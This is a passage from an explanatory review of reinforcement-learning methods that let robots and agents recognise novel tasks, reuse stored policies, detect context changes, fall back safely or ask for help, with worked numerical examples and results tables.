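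When an agent's next action could cause irreversible harm, the agent needs evidence of a change before it acts, such as unfamiliar states or disagreement among its models. If these signals can't reveal the change, as when water looks like dry concrete, the agent can rely only on the base rate of such changes and must decide whether that rate is high enough to justify holding back.

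## How does an agent tell a returning task from a new one?

When the pipe leaks a second time, the robot's alarm goes off as it did the first time, because the floor no longer matches its dry-floor policy. The robot's policy library now has an entry for wet floors, so the robot only needs to load that entry and drive on. If the liquid is oil, the same alarm goes off, but neither the dry-floor policy nor the wet-floor policy is safe. To respond correctly, the robot has to compare its experience with every stored task and notice when none fits.

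### Bayesian Policy Reuse

Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, treat this comparison as a probability problem. Their method is meant for short tasks, such as a museum display that must adapt to a visitor's gestures before the visitor gives up. The agent gets a few attempts at an unknown task. It has no time to learn a new policy, so it picks one from its library for each attempt.

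Before deployment, the agent runs every policy on every known task and builds two models. The performance model P(U | τ, π) gives the distribution of the return U when policy π runs on task τ. The observation model P(σ | τ, π) gives the probability of each signal σ, which can be anything observable that correlates with performance. Rosman and colleagues suggest using individual transitions, single rewards or the return of a whole episode as the signal. Transitions contain the most detail but need the most data to model.

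The agent then keeps a belief β(τ), a probability for each known task, and repeats three steps:

1. It chooses a policy using its belief and the performance model.
2. It runs the policy for one episode and observes a signal σ.
3. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

β<sub>t</sub>(τ) = P(σ | τ, π) β<sub>t−1</sub>(τ) / Σ<sub>τ′</sub> P(σ | τ′, π) β<sub>t−1</sub>(τ′)

Their first example is a robot golfer with four clubs and only three shots. The clubs hit the ball about 115, 150, 180 and 215 yards, and the robot has practised on holes at 110, 150, 170 and 220 yards. It can't measure the distance to a new hole and sees only roughly where each ball lands. Suppose it can tell whether a ball stopped within 15 yards of the hole, short of that range or beyond it. The new hole is 170 yards away, and the robot tries the 150-yard club first.

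| | 110 yards | 150 yards | 170 yards | 220 yards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability of landing short with the 150-yard club | 0 | 0.006 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Belief after the first shot lands short | 0% | 0.3% | 44% | 55% |
| Probability of landing long with the 215-yard club | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Belief after the second shot lands long | 0% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

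After the first shot, the 215-yard club has the smallest expected miss, about 24 yards against 27 for the 180-yard club, so the robot tries it next. The ball flies far past the hole, which almost rules out 220 yards. For its last shot, the robot takes the 180-yard club, and the ball should stop about 10 yards from the hole. The robot could choose that club without testing it here because it had inferred from the other two shots which hole it was probably facing.

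An agent that always picks the policy with the highest expected return may settle for a mediocre one that never produces evidence for a better one. The simplest remedy is to try a random policy now and then. The agent can also draw a task at random from its belief and use the best policy for that task. A third option is to give each policy credit for the information it would provide:

score(π) = Ũ(π) − κ H(β | π)

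Ũ(π) is the expected return, and H(β | π) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that the agent expects its belief to have after running π. The constant κ determines how much return the agent gives up for information. Another version weights information by the number of attempts left, so the agent explores less as the task nears its end.

### How a bad match gets 99% of the belief

Suppose the robot's library contains the dry floor and the wet floor, and the robot starts with 50% belief in each. It then drives onto oil. What it measures there would have a probability of 0.0001 on a wet floor and 0.000001 on a dry one. Its belief in the wet floor becomes

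0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001) = 99%

although the measurement is very improbable on either floor. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the belief would also be 99%, and that time it would be justified. Bayes' rule divides by the sum over known tasks, so only the ratio between them affects the result. More evidence makes things worse, because a second reading of the same kind raises the belief to 99.99%.

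The robot therefore loads its wet-floor entry and starts to brake 0.9 metres from the rack. If the oil reduces the friction coefficient to 0.1, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the rack at about 1.5 metres per second, faster than when it used the dry-floor policy on water.

Rosman and colleagues judge their method by library regret, which has the same gap. Library regret is the return of the best policy in the library minus the return of the policy the agent chose. If every policy in the library crashes the robot and earns the same return, the regret is zero. This measure is reasonable for a museum display that has no time to learn a better policy, but a warehouse robot could stop and ask for help.

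### Testing the return

A simple fix is to check whether the chosen policy works. In *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compare the policy's average return over several episodes with a preset threshold. If the average is too low, the agent learns a new policy, adds it to the library and goes back to reusing policies. The test doesn't compare policies with each other, so a return of −900 is bad even if every other policy would do worse.

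Liu and colleagues also changed the signal the agent uses to identify its task. Many earlier versions used the return of a whole episode, so the agent could not update its belief until the episode ended. Liu and colleagues fit one dynamics model to each stored task and compute how probable each new transition is under each model, so the agent can change policy in the middle of an episode. This also makes the library easier to extend. When an eleventh task and policy are added to a library of ten tasks and ten policies, the older approach has to test 21 more task-policy combinations, while theirs needs one more dynamics model.

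They tested five simulated domains on target tasks far from anything in the library:

| Domain | Return with Bayesian Policy Reuse | Return with the absolute test and new learning |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation in a plane | −895 | −40 |
| Pole on a cart | 34 | 96 |
| Lunar lander | −33 | −25 |
| Four-legged robot | −288 | −70 |
| Humanoid robot | 344 | 1,348 |

The differences are mostly large, but plain Bayesian Policy Reuse can't learn, so it had little chance of doing well on these tasks. Recognising that a task is new also doesn't ensure the agent will learn it well. The lander barely improved, although the same method averaged about 260 on landings similar to stored ones.

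The tests also included no borderline cases. In the navigation domain, the familiar goals were at most 0.5 units from a stored goal and the new ones were at least 7 units away, so almost any sensible threshold would separate them. A goal 2 units away would have been more informative, because the old policy might be good enough there.

A return test has the same delay as any other reward signal, and it can also misclassify a hard task as new. If the manager moves the delivery point twice as far away, even the best policy may earn less than the threshold. The robot would then learn a policy for that route, find its return still too low and start learning another.

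### Reserving probability for an unseen task

The other repair changes the belief itself, by adding an entry for "none of these". A Chinese restaurant process provides a prior probability for that entry. It takes its name from a restaurant where each customer either joins a table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. After n trips, of which n<sub>i</sub> belonged to task i, the prior probabilities for the next trip are

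P(task i) = n<sub>i</sub> / (n + α) and P(new task) = α / (n + α)

where a larger α makes new tasks more likely. Nagabandi, Finn and Levine use such a prior in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) to decide when a robot needs another dynamics model.

Suppose the robot has made 60 dry trips and 39 wet ones, and α is 1. The prior is then 60% for dry, 39% for wet and 1% for new. The engineer must also specify how probable a reading is in a task nobody has seen, and chooses 0.01 for readings like the one on the oil. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and normalising gives 72% for a new task, 28% for the wet floor and less than 1% for the dry one. A second reading like it raises the belief in a new task to 99.6%.

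This result depends heavily on the engineer's guess at the likelihood of such a reading in a new task. If the guess were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the probability of a new task after the first reading would be only about 2.5%. An engineer who spreads the probability over a huge range of readings has to give each one very little, so the known tasks come out as more probable even when they fit badly. The prior probability of a new task also falls as the robot gains experience. After 10,000 trips it is about 0.01%, which suits a warehouse whose floor stays the same better than one whose floor is about to change.

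*Reinforcement Learning In Presence Of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* uses a related prior, the sticky hierarchical Dirichlet process, which favours staying in the current task. Its method infers the number of tasks from the data and then removes spurious ones. This could remove the duplicate entries for the same dry floor that false alarms add to a library.

### Distances between stored environments

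An agent can compare environments directly if its designer knows which properties matter. *Fast Context Adaptation in Cost-Aware Continual Learning* (Lahmer, Mason and colleagues, 2023) applies this to an agent that divides the capacity of a network link between file transfers and interactive traffic such as video calls. Each environment is described by two numbers, the average number of active users of each kind of traffic. When these numbers change, the agent finds the nearest stored environment by Euclidean distance. If the distance is below a threshold, the agent starts from that environment's policy and adapts it with a short period of training. Otherwise it trains from scratch, which takes more link capacity away from users because the training data travel over the same link.

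In one simulation, the traffic changed every 500 seconds, 128 times in all. An agent that started from the nearest stored policy did clearly better than one that kept its previous policy or picked a stored one at random.

The distance rule has one exception. If both kinds of traffic have decreased, the agent keeps its current policy regardless of the distance, because the new environment is easier. How useful a policy is depends on the direction of the change. The robot can safely use its wet-floor entry on dry concrete, but using the dry-floor entry on water leads to a crash. Distance is the same in both directions, so a gate that relies only on distance would treat these two mistakes alike.

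Lahmer and colleagues acknowledge that averages can miss a change, since traffic may become more erratic while its average stays the same. The method also requires the agent to measure the relevant properties, which for the robot would include friction, something it can't see.

### Context detection since 2006

In context detection, an agent divides a continuous stream of experience into tasks without being told where one ends. *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) presents an influential early method, RL-CD. The agent keeps several partial models of the environment, tracks how well each one predicts what happens, and uses the model that currently predicts best, along with its policy. It recognises a returning task when an old model starts to predict better than the current one. If even the best model falls below a minimum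 accuracy, the agent creates a new one. RL-CD did better than two traditional learning algorithms, but it stores its models as tables, which limits it to small environments.

Fifteen years later, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-delay Adaptation In Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning Via Online High-confidence Change-point Detection*, extended the idea to neural networks. They objected that most related methods need advance training, or prior knowledge of how many tasks there are or when they change. Their method, MBCD, uses an ensemble of networks to estimate how probable recent transitions are. It tracks this evidence with cumulative sums to determine whether the current task continues, an earlier one has returned or a new one has begun. It is designed to detect changes as early as possible while limiting the false-alarm rate. On simulated robots, MBCD outperformed several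 learning methods, including some designed for changing environments.

Dick, Nath and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, object that training such an ensemble can take a lot of computation. Their method, SWOKS, compares batches of experience instead of making predictions. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one batch must move to match the other. When each point is a single number, one sorts both batches and pairs the numbers in order. Turning 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 5 takes moves of 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is √(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.4. In SWOKS, each point consists of many numbers, including the action, the reward and the network's internal code for the observation, so the method projects the points onto many directions and combines the distances along them.

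SWOKS repeatedly measures the distance between the newest batch and an older one. These distances stay similar while the task stays the same. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the latest group of distances with the previous group, and SWOKS declares a change if the p-value falls below 0.001. The agent repeats this test indefinitely, so false alarms would still build up. Dick and colleagues therefore multiply the older distances by a factor β of 1.1, so that a small increase no longer triggers an alarm.

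After an alarm, the agent has to run its stored policies one after another, because its experience depends on the policy as well as the task. If the test finds no significant difference between the new data and the data stored with a policy, the agent adopts that policy. If the new data differ significantly from the data for every stored task, the agent treats the task as new.

The test can give good evidence that two tasks differ, but finding no difference is only weak evidence that they are the same. With n distances in each group, SWOKS detects a change only if the gap between the two cumulative distributions is larger than √(7.6/n). This threshold is 0.28 for n = 100 but 1.04 for n = 7, and the gap can't exceed 1, so an agent with only 7 distances per group would accept any task as familiar. Dick and colleagues concede that the test can't prove two tasks are the same, but consider it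 reasonable to treat indistinguishable tasks as one. In a grid world, SWOKS once misidentified the second task as the first without any loss of reward, which supports their view.

The main test of SWOKS used four tasks that looked the same and had the same dynamics but gave rewards in different places, and the agent went through the sequence twice. SWOKS appeared to learn all four, while a competing method with a single network and no task labels couldn't keep performing well on all of them. On a simulated runner, MBCD gave some different tasks the same label, which lowered its reward, although it ran without one of its usual components. SWOKS also depends on its settings. With β set to 1.4, it labelled the second, third and fourth tasks as the first.

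SWOKS protects stored policies by saving a backup every 50 training iterations. When the agent detects a task change, it discards the latest version of the policy, which may already have learned from the new task, and restores the backup. This would help the robot whose wet-floor entry slowly adapts to dry concrete only if the agent detected the change before the backups had adapted too.

Trying out stored policies takes longer as the library grows. Dick and colleagues argue that such trials are sometimes unavoidable. If a reward may be in any of four corners and nothing else has changed, the agent has to visit the corners to find it. The robot could look for a moved delivery point in the same way and waste only a few trips, but on an oily floor each wrong policy it tries may end in a collision.

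### Choosing what to reuse by similarity

An agent can combine parts of several policies instead of looking for one stored task that matches. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this called Adaptive Mask Selection and Composition (AMSC). All the policies share one neural network with fixed weights, and each policy is a mask that turns some of the network's connections on and the rest off. Each policy has a score for every connection, and the connection is on if its score is zero or higher. The agent can therefore combine policies by taking a weighted average of their scores.

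To compare tasks, AMSC converts a batch of states, actions and rewards into a vector called a Wasserstein embedding. It distributes the samples among a fixed set of reference points, keeping them as close as possible to their assigned points overall. For each reference point, it records the difference between that point and the average of its assigned samples. If the reference points are 0 and 10 and the samples are 1, 3, 9 and 13, the averages are 2 and 11 and the differences are 2 and 1. Batches with similar distributions produce similar vectors, so AMSC compares the vectors by cosine similarity.

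It then converts the similarities into z-scores, which measure how far each one is above or below the average for the library. A function called sparsemax turns these into weights. It subtracts the same number from every z-score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights add up to 1. For a library of four tasks, this might give:

| Stored task | Similarity | z-score | Weight |
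|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.15 | 66% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 34% |
| C | 0.30 | −0.82 | 0 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.15 | 0 |

If AMSC selects m old masks, the new mask gets a share of 1/(m + 1) and the old ones divide the rest. Here the new mask gets 33%, A gets 44% and B gets 22%. AMSC trains only the new mask. It first rescales all the masks to the same size so that large scores can't override these shares. It repeats the selection as more data arrive.

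Nath and colleagues tested AMSC on three sequences of tasks, with seven runs each. Besides MiniGrid, they used CT-graph, a set of decision trees with rare rewards, and Continual World, a set of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. They report the area under the performance curve (AUC), which is high if the agent learns quickly and well. This measure is unrelated to AUROC. They also report forward transfer, which is zero for an agent that learns from scratch. The table gives AUC first and forward transfer second.

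| Method | CT-graph | MiniGrid | Continual World |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMSC | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.48, −1.21 |
| Learning from scratch | 0.22, 0 | 0.23, 0 | 0.41, 0 |
| Mask-BLC, which learns weights for all old masks | 0.27, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.12 |
| MOSAIC, which requires a minimum similarity | 0.81, 0.79 | 0.29, −0.50 | 0.26, −4.76 |
| Replay of surprising experience | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.42, −0.13 | not tested |

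AMSC forgot nothing in any of the three. Replay was slightly better on CT-graph, but its performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On Continual World, AMSC has a higher average AUC than learning from scratch but strongly negative transfer. Both can happen because the benchmark calculates transfer by dividing the change in AUC by 1 minus the AUC from scratch. If an agent reaches an AUC of 0.95 from scratch but 0.85 with old masks, its transfer on that task is −2, which outweighs moderate gains on several others. By the ninth task, AMSC gave old masks 78% of the weight in the network that chooses actions, compared with 46% for Mask-BLC. AMSC also divides the weight among masks the same way in every layer of the network, while Mask-BLC learns a separate division for each layer. Nath and colleagues conclude that finding relevant policies and working out how to combine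 them are different problems.

The evidence that AMSC finds relevant policies is stronger. When the experimenters replaced the selected masks with random ones but kept the number and the weights, AUC fell to 0.35 on CT-graph and 0.36 on MiniGrid. They also measured directly how much each old policy helped with each new task. This benefit correlated with similarity at 0.67 on CT-graph and 0.48 on MiniGrid, so similarity accounts for roughly 45% and 23% of its variation. On CT-graph, the pairs AMSC regularly selected raised AUC by 0.66 on average and none did harm, while the other pairs raised it by 0.02 on average. On MiniGrid, AMSC regularly selected only 19 of the 47 pairs that would have helped.

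These results concern which policies to reuse once the agent knows a task has started. The experimenters told AMSC when each task began, and it can't detect when nothing in its library fits. If the four similarities in the example were 0.09, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.02, the z-scores and weights would be the same. Because the weights always add up to 1, AMSC selects at least one old mask and gives the old masks at least half the weight, even when the task is unlike any earlier one. A language-model agent that retrieves the stored plan with the most similar text has the same weakness if it sets no minimum similarity.

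MOSAIC does set a minimum, yet it did worse than AMSC in all three tests. MOSAIC also learns its weights by trial and error, so these results don't clearly show that absolute matching is worse. However, AMSC with learned weights still scored 0.60 on MiniGrid, about twice as much as MOSAIC, so the way MOSAIC selects masks may be part of the problem. A minimum can exclude useful policies if it is too strict or admit harmful ones if it is too lenient. Nath and colleagues leave the question of when an agent should reuse nothing to future work.

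AMSC also starts a new mask at every task boundary, even when an old task returns. If the robot used AMSC, it would store a second wet-floor entry after the second leak, partly copied from the first entry.

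## What should the agent do when it judges a situation new?

If the robot drives onto oil and nothing in its policy library fits, it still has to choose an action within a tenth of a second. Its options differ in what they need and in what can go wrong:

| Response | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A state in which standing still is safe | The robot blocks others or can't stop in time |
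| Hand over to a simple, safe controller | A controller whose assumptions still hold | The new situation breaks those assumptions too |
| Ask a person or a stronger system | A helper who is free and answers in time | The answer comes late or is wrong |
| Switch to a stored policy | An entry that fits | The best match may still be a bad one |
| Fine-tune the current policy | Practice in the new situation | The robot forgets the old task |
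| Learn a new policy from scratch | Far more practice | The robot makes many mistakes while learning |

The first four responses leave the stored policies unchanged, so the robot can go back to them as soon as an alarm turns out to be false. Fine-tuning overwrites a policy the robot may need again, which is a good reason to try the reversible responses first if they are safe.

### Stopping and handing over

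Stopping depends on the same dynamics that may have changed, so braking on oil half a metre from the rack does not prevent the crash. A drone has even fewer safe places to stop. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that has to avoid a large fire engine. Even if it follows a seemingly safe instruction such as "land in a parking lot", it might hit people there.

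A safety controller lets the agent keep moving. Hodge and colleagues describe a design by Musau and colleagues in which a separate program calculates which states the system could soon reach. If it detects a danger, it passes control from the learned policy to the safety controller. For the warehouse robot, this calculation depends on friction. If the program uses the friction value for dry concrete, it detects no danger half a metre from the rack, even when the floor is wet. To allow for a wet floor, an engineer could limit the robot to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, it stops in 0.38 metres on water but would still need 1.15 metres on oil.

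### WorldCloner: rules, violations and imagined practice

These responses don't teach the robot to drive on oil. WorldCloner, the rule-learning agent of Balloch and colleagues, is designed to learn quickly after a change. It uses a neural network as its policy and a set of rules to model the environment. Each rule has a condition on the state, an action and an effect. The condition gives a minimum and maximum for each numerical feature, such as position, and a list of permitted values for features such as colour.

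After each step of training, WorldCloner compares what happened with its rules:

- If a rule covers the state and predicts the right effect, nothing changes.
- If a rule has the right action and effect but its condition excludes the state, WorldCloner widens the condition.
- If a rule covers the state but predicts the wrong effect, WorldCloner splits the condition so that it no longer covers that state.
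- If no rule has the right action and effect, WorldCloner writes a new one for exactly that state.

Suppose an agent has a rule that "forward" moves it one cell ahead from any of cells 1 to 6, and it hits a wall at cell 4. The agent then limits the rule to cells 1 to 3 and 5 to 6, and adds a new rule that "forward" has no effect at cell 4. This correction takes one observation, whereas a neural world model may need many. In an empty grid world, the rules predicted the next step almost perfectly after about 2,000 steps, though such a world is easier to predict because nothing in it happens by chance.

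WorldCloner stops learning once the policy and the rules are good enough, and starts again after two rule violations in a row. Suppose the yellow key no longer opens a door. WorldCloner deletes the old rule and adds one stating that unlocking with the yellow key has no effect. It then uses the rules to simulate many attempts at the door, none of which leads to a reward, so the policy gradually selects the yellow key less often and other actions more often. When the agent happens to try the blue key, the door opens, and the agent can then practise the new route in simulation too.

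The rules may be wrong, so the policy also trains on real experience. Balloch and colleagues used 60% real and 40% imagined experience. With more imagined experience, the agent did not fully recover its performance.

They compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2, whose policy trains only on imagined experience, and with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that has no world model. Neither rival had a novelty detector, so both kept learning throughout. The table gives the number of real steps each agent took after the change to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs:

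| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner needed fewer real steps than PPO every time, but DreamerV2 needed the fewest after the change of key. DreamerV2 used far more computation, making 382 million policy updates to WorldCloner's 1.6 million. Results also varied widely between runs, so the small gap on deadly lava is weak evidence of a real difference.

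When lava became harmless, WorldCloner's policy trained on about 138,000 real and imagined steps in total, almost the same number as PPO's, so its advantage came entirely from replacing real steps with imagined ones. After the change of key, WorldCloner also trained on 28% fewer total steps than PPO.

Even WorldCloner's step count is high for a physical robot. At ten steps a second, 980,000 steps would take 27 hours, and the test environment was a grid of only 64 cells. In the test with deadly lava, the agent could die repeatedly while learning, and the step count doesn't show how often it died. Imagined practice reduces the number of real mistakes, but the agent still has to make some before its model is right. Balloch lists learning from safe exploration as future work. His thesis also compares eleven ways of exploring after a change. A method that adds noise to the network's weights did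 well both after the change of key and on a simulated walker whose thighs had grown longer, though a method that adapts quickly may still do a lot of damage while learning.

### Learning only the missing part

After the change of key, the agent still has to walk to the door and from there to the goal. An agent that retrains its whole policy may have to relearn those parts too. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a robot avoids this by learning only how to get past an obstacle. The robot's planner searches for a sequence of skills that leads to the goal. In one task, the robot has to move along a row of cells and switch on a light, but a door missing from the planner's model blocks the way.

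The planner sends a "stuck" signal when the conditions for the next skill don't hold. A "bridge policy", which the robot learns by reinforcement learning, then takes over. It can use the robot's ordinary actions and one extra action called CallPlanner, which returns control to the planner. The planner makes a new plan from the current state and follows it until the robot reaches the goal, runs out of time or gets stuck again. The learning algorithm treats this replanning and execution as a single action.

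The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.8. Suppose it takes two actions to open the door and eleven more to reach the light and switch it on. A policy that does everything itself gets the reward on the 13th action, so its return is 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 0.07. A policy that opens the door and then calls the planner gets the reward on the third action, so its return is 0.8², or 0.64. Calling the planner while the door is closed earns nothing. The robot therefore learns when to hand control back to the planner without anyone specifying when.

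The bridge policy receives information only about the object nearest to the robot, here the door, so the same policy works for every door. Li and colleagues tested it in three simulated environments, with eight runs in each. In two of them, it converged after about 150 practice attempts of at most 100 steps each. It could then handle larger tasks with several doors. A version without CallPlanner learned to get past the first obstacle but then got stuck.

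These results depend on failures that the robot can detect before any harm is done. A closed door stops the robot without harming it, but on the wet floor the robot gets no "stuck" signal until it has hit the rack. Li and colleagues do not address unsafe actions. They also learn a single bridge policy for all obstacles, which they expect to fail when an environment contains several kinds of novelty.

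### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

An agent should check whether the novelty matters before it spends hours learning. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) divide this check between two models. Their system, AESOP, controls a delivery drone.

An object detector describes what the drone's camera shows, and a small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The novelty score is low if the embedding is close to those of earlier, uneventful flights. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores for familiar situations, a larger language model uses the description to decide whether the drone should continue or use one of its fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

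The drone keeps flying while the larger model works, so a fallback that was possible when the alarm went off may be out of reach when the answer arrives. AESOP therefore plans a path to every available fallback and makes all the paths identical for the first K steps, where K covers the longest time the model may need. The drone follows this shared part while it waits, which usually slows it down. If the model classifies the novelty as harmless, the drone resumes its task. In a test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the drone then landed as planned. When another drone occupied the landing pad, the test drone landed elsewhere.

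In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen. A method that prepared fallbacks but ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that started planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. These figures don't show whether the language model chose well.

They also assume that it answers within 1.5 seconds. In Sinha and colleagues' own measurements, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 when it wrote out its reasoning. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would cover 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. Newer models may be faster, but a bad network connection can delay the answer past any limit.

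The second stage can also dismiss a real danger. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, it chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. Suppose the fast score raises 300 alarms, of which 100 are dangerous. At those rates, the second stage prevents 180 needless diversions but lets the taxi continue in 11 dangerous cases. The second stage is therefore worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 16 times as harmful as a needless diversion. If a robot's collisions are as bad as 200 halts, acting on every alarm would be better.

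FORTRESS, the 2025 system of Ganai and colleagues, does the slow reasoning before any alarm. While a drone flies normally, a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, marks possible landing places, and another model lists general dangers such as "near human". Each step takes about 4 to 16 seconds. When an alarm comes, the drone needs 0.011 seconds to check a place against the list and 1.28 seconds to plan a path. The check compares embeddings and can distinguish a ladder, which is safe, from a person on a ladder, which is dangerous.

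Ganai and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of dangerous and safe cases that a method gets right:

| Method | Boat (text) | Car (text) | Walking robot (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking o3-mini on the spot | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

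The best version of FORTRESS beats the slow model, o3-mini, in every test, but which version is best varies from test to test. An engineer without dangerous examples to test on can't tell which version to install, and the wrong one may do worse than o3-mini. FORTRESS also keeps the same distance from each hazard regardless of friction or wind.

Two monitors can also be used to detect different types of failure. Sentinel, in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), checks whether a robot's successive plans for its next movements agree with each other. A stalled robot may pass this check by repeating the same plan, so a vision-language model is also used to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

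### When to ask for help

An agent can ask a helper for the judgement it lacks, but each request takes the helper's time. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) study an agent, the "novice", that has mastered its training tasks and then faces harder or different ones. At every step, a coordination rule determines whether the novice or an expert acts. The rule can therefore return control to the novice, which most earlier work did not allow.

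Each step the expert takes lowers the score by a fraction α of the average reward per step that the expert would earn alone. Suppose the expert alone would earn 10 points in 100 steps, an average of 0.1, and α is 0.5. Each expert step then deducts 0.05 points, so using the expert throughout leaves 5 points. An agent that uses the expert for 20 steps and still earns 9 points scores 8. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for six values of α into one figure.

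The novice agent never meets the expert during training, so it can't try out coordination rules with the expert. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate their interaction on the training tasks. The novice acts as the expert, and a weaker copy, trained on only a few of the tasks, acts as the novice. The researchers then choose the threshold or rate of asking that works best in the simulation.

The study compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including grid worlds, video games and a robot arm. Some methods ask for help when the agent's action probabilities show little confidence. Others use Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. The simplest method asks for help at random, at a rate chosen during rehearsal.

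No method was the best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which suggests that those methods often asked at the wrong moments. The confidence rules, which use action probabilities, did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Action probabilities are weak evidence of novelty, but a request for help is useful when the novice is about to do badly, whether or not the situation is new. The comparison also includes only one type of novelty detector, which does not check predictions of the next state.

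Danesh and colleagues also trained a coordination rule by reinforcement learning, which did substantially better than the other methods in 10 environments. But it was trained with the real expert on the test tasks, so its results show how much room there is for improvement, not what an agent could achieve without that training. Such rules usually worked better when given the raw observations as well as the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't develop a readily usable measure of its own uncertainty. Their experts were programs that could be consulted for a fixed penalty per step, whereas human helpers may be busy, as in the San Francisco blackout.

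An agent also has to know what kind of help it needs. The robot in the work of Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, samples several possible actions from its policy and uses a world model to predict the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and gives each a probability of being what the user asked for. It also gives a probability to "none of the above". The robot keeps the plausible options, with a cutoff set by conformal prediction, and responds according to what is left:

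- If one action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question, such as which of two racks the user meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to demonstrate the correct movement and learns from that.

Answering a question takes less effort than giving a demonstration, so this distinction saves work. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over methods that don't calibrate the model's confidence. Their method also guarantees a minimum rate of correct decisions, but, like other conformal guarantees, it doesn't cover an oil spill if the calibration data included none.

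A request for help can also interrupt an agent that was about to succeed. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) finds that this happens with language-model agents when any high uncertainty triggers an intervention. The signal that best identifies a failing run is also not the best guide to when to intervene. The paper proposes estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome at each step, and limiting how often the system disturbs successful runs. In the wet-floor example, the prediction error is clearest when the robot brakes at the rack, but help would have been most useful several metres earlier.

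### Keeping the old policy and returning to it

The simplest safeguard is to freeze a copy of the policy before adapting it. The copy needs its own novelty score and threshold. If the robot has only one score and threshold and recalibrates them on oil, it can no longer use them to detect when the old policy applies.

The agent can also protect the policy by putting what it learns in a separate module. Yuan and colleagues use residual learning, in which the original policy stays fixed and a second network learns a correction to its actions. If the old policy brakes too late on a wet floor, the correction makes the agent brake earlier. Switching the correction off restores the old behaviour exactly. The bridge policy has the same advantage because the robot learns it without changing the planner.

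WorldCloner has no such protection. It retrains its only policy and deletes the rule about the yellow key, so if someone put the old lock back, it would have to learn that rule again. In the published algorithm, learning stays on after the first alarm.

To return to an old policy, the robot needs evidence that the novelty has passed. Crossing the aisle at walking pace provides none, so the robot has to test the floor deliberately by braking where it has plenty of room.

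The robot should also need more than the absence of an alarm before it returns to its dry-floor policy, or it may switch back and forth on a half-dry floor. Suppose it returns only after ten test brakings in a row with a prediction error below 0.03 metres per second. If brakings are independent and 98% of those on a dry floor meet this limit, the robot passes at the first attempt 82% of the time. If half of the brakings on a damp floor meet it, the robot passes about once in 1,000 attempts. It must test where the water was, because ten good brakings at the dry end of the aisle are not evidence that the rest of the floor has dried.

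## How well do detectors work on reinforcement-learning policies?

An agent can stop, ask for help or adapt in time only if its gate raises an alarm soon after something changes. Researchers mostly test this in simulation. They train a policy, freeze it, add a fault such as sensor noise or a heavier load, and measure how well a novelty score separates steps with the fault from steps without it. Many studies report AUROCs above 0.9, but these figures depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose and which steps they compared.

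### Two benchmarks from 2021

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, control a pendulum and play the video game Pong. For the cart and pole, they set gravity, the two masses, the pole's length and the force on the cart to between a tenth and ten times their usual values. They changed the pendulum's physics in a similar way, and corrupted the images in Pong with noise, blur or coarse pixels. They then tested the detectors on the altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

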